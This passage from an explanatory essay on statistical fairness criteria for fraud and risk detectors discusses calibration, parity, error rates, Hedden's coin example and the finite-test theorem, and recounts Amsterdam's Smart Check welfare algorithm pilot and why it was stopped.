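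Chouldechova finds parity hard to motivate for predictions of reoffending. Parity can also move audits away from true positives. In the earlier example of a calibrated score, 1,000 members of A and 500 members of B scored 0.4, and everyone else scored 0. An office with 1,500 audits could check everyone who scored 0.4 and find all 600 positives. Under parity, it would have to audit 1,200 members of A and 300 of B. It would then check 200 members of A who scored 0 and miss 80 positives among the 200 members of B who scored 0.4 but were not audited.

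### Parity as a legal test

Bargh and colleagues report that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted parity because it requires no labels. They recommend examining base rates before enforcing or relying on parity, and they want existing legal frameworks to change accordingly.

Their advice matters because a gap in flag rates proves that at least one error rate differs between the groups if base rates are equal, but not if base rates differ. In the running example, the detector with equal error rates flags 10% of A and 12.6% of B. The lower rate is 79% of the higher, so this detector narrowly fails the American 80% rule. The detector with equal flag rates passes, although it is 1.7 times as likely to flag an innocent member of A as an innocent member of B.

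This advice is hard to follow with outlier detectors, because estimating base rates requires labels. A few hundred random checks give only a rough estimate, and records of past arrests or audits may reflect past scrutiny rather than how common the property is.

### Hedden's coins

In 2021 the philosopher Brian Hedden argued that calibration within groups is the only commonly used statistical criterion that could be necessary for fairness. *People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022), a reply to Hedden, sets out his argument. Each person gets a coin to toss once, labeled with its true probability of landing heads. The predictor reports each person's label as their score, which seems perfectly fair. The people then go into two rooms, which represent two social groups. The labels in one room are close to 0 and 1, while those in the other are closer to 0.5.

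The table shows a version with 100 people in each room. The predictor flags everyone whose label is above 0.5, and the figures are expected values.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 60 labelled 0.8, 40 labelled 0.05 | 50 labelled 0.6, 50 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate (coin lands heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Flag rate | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 96% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 24% | 40% |
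| Precision | 80% | 60% |
| Heads among the unflagged | 5% | 40% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.23 | 0.48 |

Hedden's example violates ten of the 11 criteria he examined, including parity, equal error rates, equal precision and both balance conditions. It satisfies calibration, because 80% of people with a label of 0.8 get heads whichever room they are in. If the predictor is fair, none of the ten violated criteria can be a necessary condition of fairness.

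These failures occur because the coins in room 2 are harder to predict. The impossibility theorems do not explain them, since the base rates are the same in both rooms. Hedden's example fails to rule out calibration as a condition of fairness, without showing that fairness requires it.

### Replies to the coin example

Viganò and colleagues object that the label on each person's coin describes that particular coin, whereas a model of fraud or reoffending estimates a person's risk from the behaviour of similar people. They consider this difference morally important, so a criterion that fair coin predictions can violate might still be necessary for fair predictions about people.

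If the predictor could see only each coin's colour and reported the average label for that colour, someone with a 0.05 coin could get a high score because of other people's coins of the same colour. The developer's choice to record colour rather than weight could also affect one room more than the other. That person would have grounds for complaint that nobody has in Hedden's example, but this doesn't settle which of the ten criteria, if any, such predictions must satisfy.

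Other philosophers doubt that even calibration is always necessary. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) equate fairness with non-discrimination and argue that violating calibration can be unfair in one setting and acceptable in another. On their view, a persuasive example in which fairness requires calibration or equal error rates does not show that fairness requires the same condition in other uses.

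Any condition that calibration implies must also hold in the coin rooms. One such condition is spanning, which requires each group's base rate to lie between its lowest and highest scores. Spanning is compatible with equal error rates, so someone whom Hedden persuades to abandon the other ten criteria could require it instead of calibration and face no impossibility theorem. Nielsen and Stewart proposed spanning as a way to avoid the impossibility results, though it rules out very little.

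### Who has to treat the groups differently

Calibration is useful because it lets an official use a score without considering anyone's group. The computer scientists Andrew Morgan and Rafael Pass proved that if base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, either the classifier treats people with the same true label differently depending on their group, or a rational person using its output must treat the groups differently.

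The detector that finds 60% of positives and flags 7.4% of innocent people in both groups has a precision of 30% in A and 47.5% in B. If a full investigation is worth the cost only when the chance of fraud is above 40%, a rational official would investigate the flagged members of B and ignore the flagged members of A. If the office forbade the official to consider groups, the official would have to use the overall precision of 34% and would investigate nobody.

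The developer could instead equalise precision and the share of positives among unflagged people, which would give the official no reason to consider a person's group. But in the running example, the detector that does this treats the groups differently, flagging 21.8% of B's innocent members and 7.4% of A's.

A designer who knows the official's threshold can sometimes avoid this conflict, as in Reich and Vijaykumar's proposal. That is harder when many users who weigh errors differently rely on the same output, which is a reason to prefer calibration in those cases.

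### The claim of the wrongly flagged

The argument for equal error rates focuses on innocent people who are flagged. If innocent members of group B are flagged twice as often as innocent members of group A, they can object that they did nothing to deserve the extra risk. Being told that flags are equally reliable in both groups won't satisfy them, since that matters mainly to the official who reads the flags.

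Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. He points out that people who describe a trade-off between calibration and equal false positive rates assume that both measure something important, and he denies that equal false positive rates do.

The calibrated score used above helps show why someone might agree. If the office flags everyone who scores 0.4, it flags 7.9% of innocent people in A (600 of 7,600) and 16.7% in B (300 of 1,800). In either group, an innocent person who scores 0.4 is certain to be flagged and one who scores 0 is certain not to be, so nobody in B faces a 16.7% risk. Moving someone from B to A without changing their features would not change whether they are flagged. B's rate is higher because a larger share of its innocent members have the same features as people who commit fraud.

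However, the developer decides which features to collect. Perhaps one more question on the form would distinguish most of B's 300 innocent people from the 200 guilty ones who share their score, but nobody thought to ask it because it is irrelevant to A. The unequal rates would then be a sign that the developer had served B poorly. This is a reason to measure false positive rates even if fairness does not require them to be equal.

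Equalising false positive rates can also do harm. The randomised repair described earlier raised B's rate to match A's by flagging about 53 more innocent people, without finding any more fraud. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about how an algorithm treats one person or group relative to another, from non-comparative ones. The repair removed a comparative complaint that A's innocent members had, but it gave the newly flagged people a non-comparative one, because they face audits they don't deserve, however the office treats anyone else.

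### What passing a list of tests proves

An office cannot avoid the choice by testing its detector against a long list of criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola write a criterion as a function of people's features, and the criterion holds if the function has the same average in both groups. For parity, the function is 1 for people the detector flags and 0 for everyone else. They prove in their Theorem 3.1 that if the groups' features have different distributions, then even when every criterion on a finite list holds, some other criterion fails.

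To see how the proof works, suppose claimants differ only in whether they rent or own their home and whether they are single or in a couple.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single renters | 25% | 35% | +10 |
| Single owners | 25% | 15% | −10 |
| Renters in couples | 25% | 15% | −10 |
| Owners in couples | 25% | 35% | +10 |

A detector that flags all renters flags half of each group, so it satisfies parity, as does one that flags all single people. The last column can be written as a vector, δ, and each criterion as a vector, v. The gap between the groups on a criterion is then the dot product of v and δ. For "renters", only the two rows for renters count, so the gap is 10 − 10 = 0. If the gap is zero for every criterion on the list, δ is at right angles to all of them. But the dot product of δ with itself is positive, so a criterion that points in the direction of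 δ must have a nonzero gap. Here that criterion amounts to comparing the combined share of single renters and owners in couples, which is 50% in A and 70% in B.

With only four types of claimant, a third well-chosen test would complete the list. Twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million types, and continuous features give infinitely many. For those, Matsui Smola and Smola use a kernel, a function that represents each distribution as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions. The same argument applies there.

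Unlike the classical theorems, this theorem holds even when base rates are equal. It is a good reason not to say that passing an audit certifies fairness. But the criterion that fails in the example would fail for every detector, including one that flagged nobody, because it depends only on who belongs to each group. Whether it matters morally that B has more single renters and more owners in couples is a separate question. Matsui Smola and Smola assume that it does when they call any remaining difference "residual unfairness".

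They also show that more tests help if an office chooses them well. The best tests follow the directions in which people's features vary most. If the variation in the j-th direction is proportional to 1/j², doubling the number of tests roughly halves the largest difference that could go undetected. An office can't use this result to decide which differences it ought to care about.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

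Amsterdam had to make this choice for Smart Check, a model that screened applications for welfare benefits. Caseworkers had been deciding which applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. The city wanted Smart Check to make that selection instead. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee would then check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit.

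The model used 15 features and excluded gender, nationality and age. Its developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these rates for the original version. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

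| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrong flags as a share of flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Base rate (worth investigating) | 60% | 47% |
| True positive rate | 59% | 44% |

The city chose to equalise the third row, which it called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the second row as too concerned with efficiency. The false positive share belongs to none of the three families. It equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of innocent people in the group, so if two groups have equal false positive shares, innocent people are more likely to be flagged in the group with a smaller proportion of them. With equal shares and the base rates in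 the table, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would be about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent Dutch one.

The original model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. To correct this, the developers reweighted the past cases used in training. They gave cases worth investigating more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if not, and did the reverse for the other cases. In the running example, weights of 1.2 for A's positives, 0.6 for B's positives, 0.99 for A's negatives and 1.04 for B's negatives would give both groups a base rate of 6%, so a model trained on the weighted cases would learn as if fraud were equally common in both.

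On test data, reweighting almost eliminated the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. The gap in wrong flags as a share of all flags grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between parents and other applicants. The theorems only rule out closing every gap at once, although Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed whenever base rates differ. A perfect model would have wrongly flagged no one in either group and had a 13-point gap in flag rates, compared with 18 points for the original model. Improving accuracy can therefore narrow all the gaps together.

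Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could pass these tests and still discriminate against women with a migration background, or against such women in certain postcodes. His objection resembles the theorem about finite lists. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, wanted the city to stop altogether, arguing that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

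The city went ahead with a pilot of the model in 2023, using nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

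Part of the excess probably came from the model's cut-off score. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applications. If 7% were the true base rate, an application at the cut-off of 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

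Chance may have contributed to the difference. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher, the difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors. The same ratio would be stronger evidence of bias if the rates of wrong flags were higher.

The city's account of its final evaluation is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Neither account is easy to verify, because Lighthouse Reports had to rely on totals the city calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

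Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm. Applications went back to the caseworkers. The city's analysis had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on their biases, but according to the Pulitzer Center, the city has postponed it several times.
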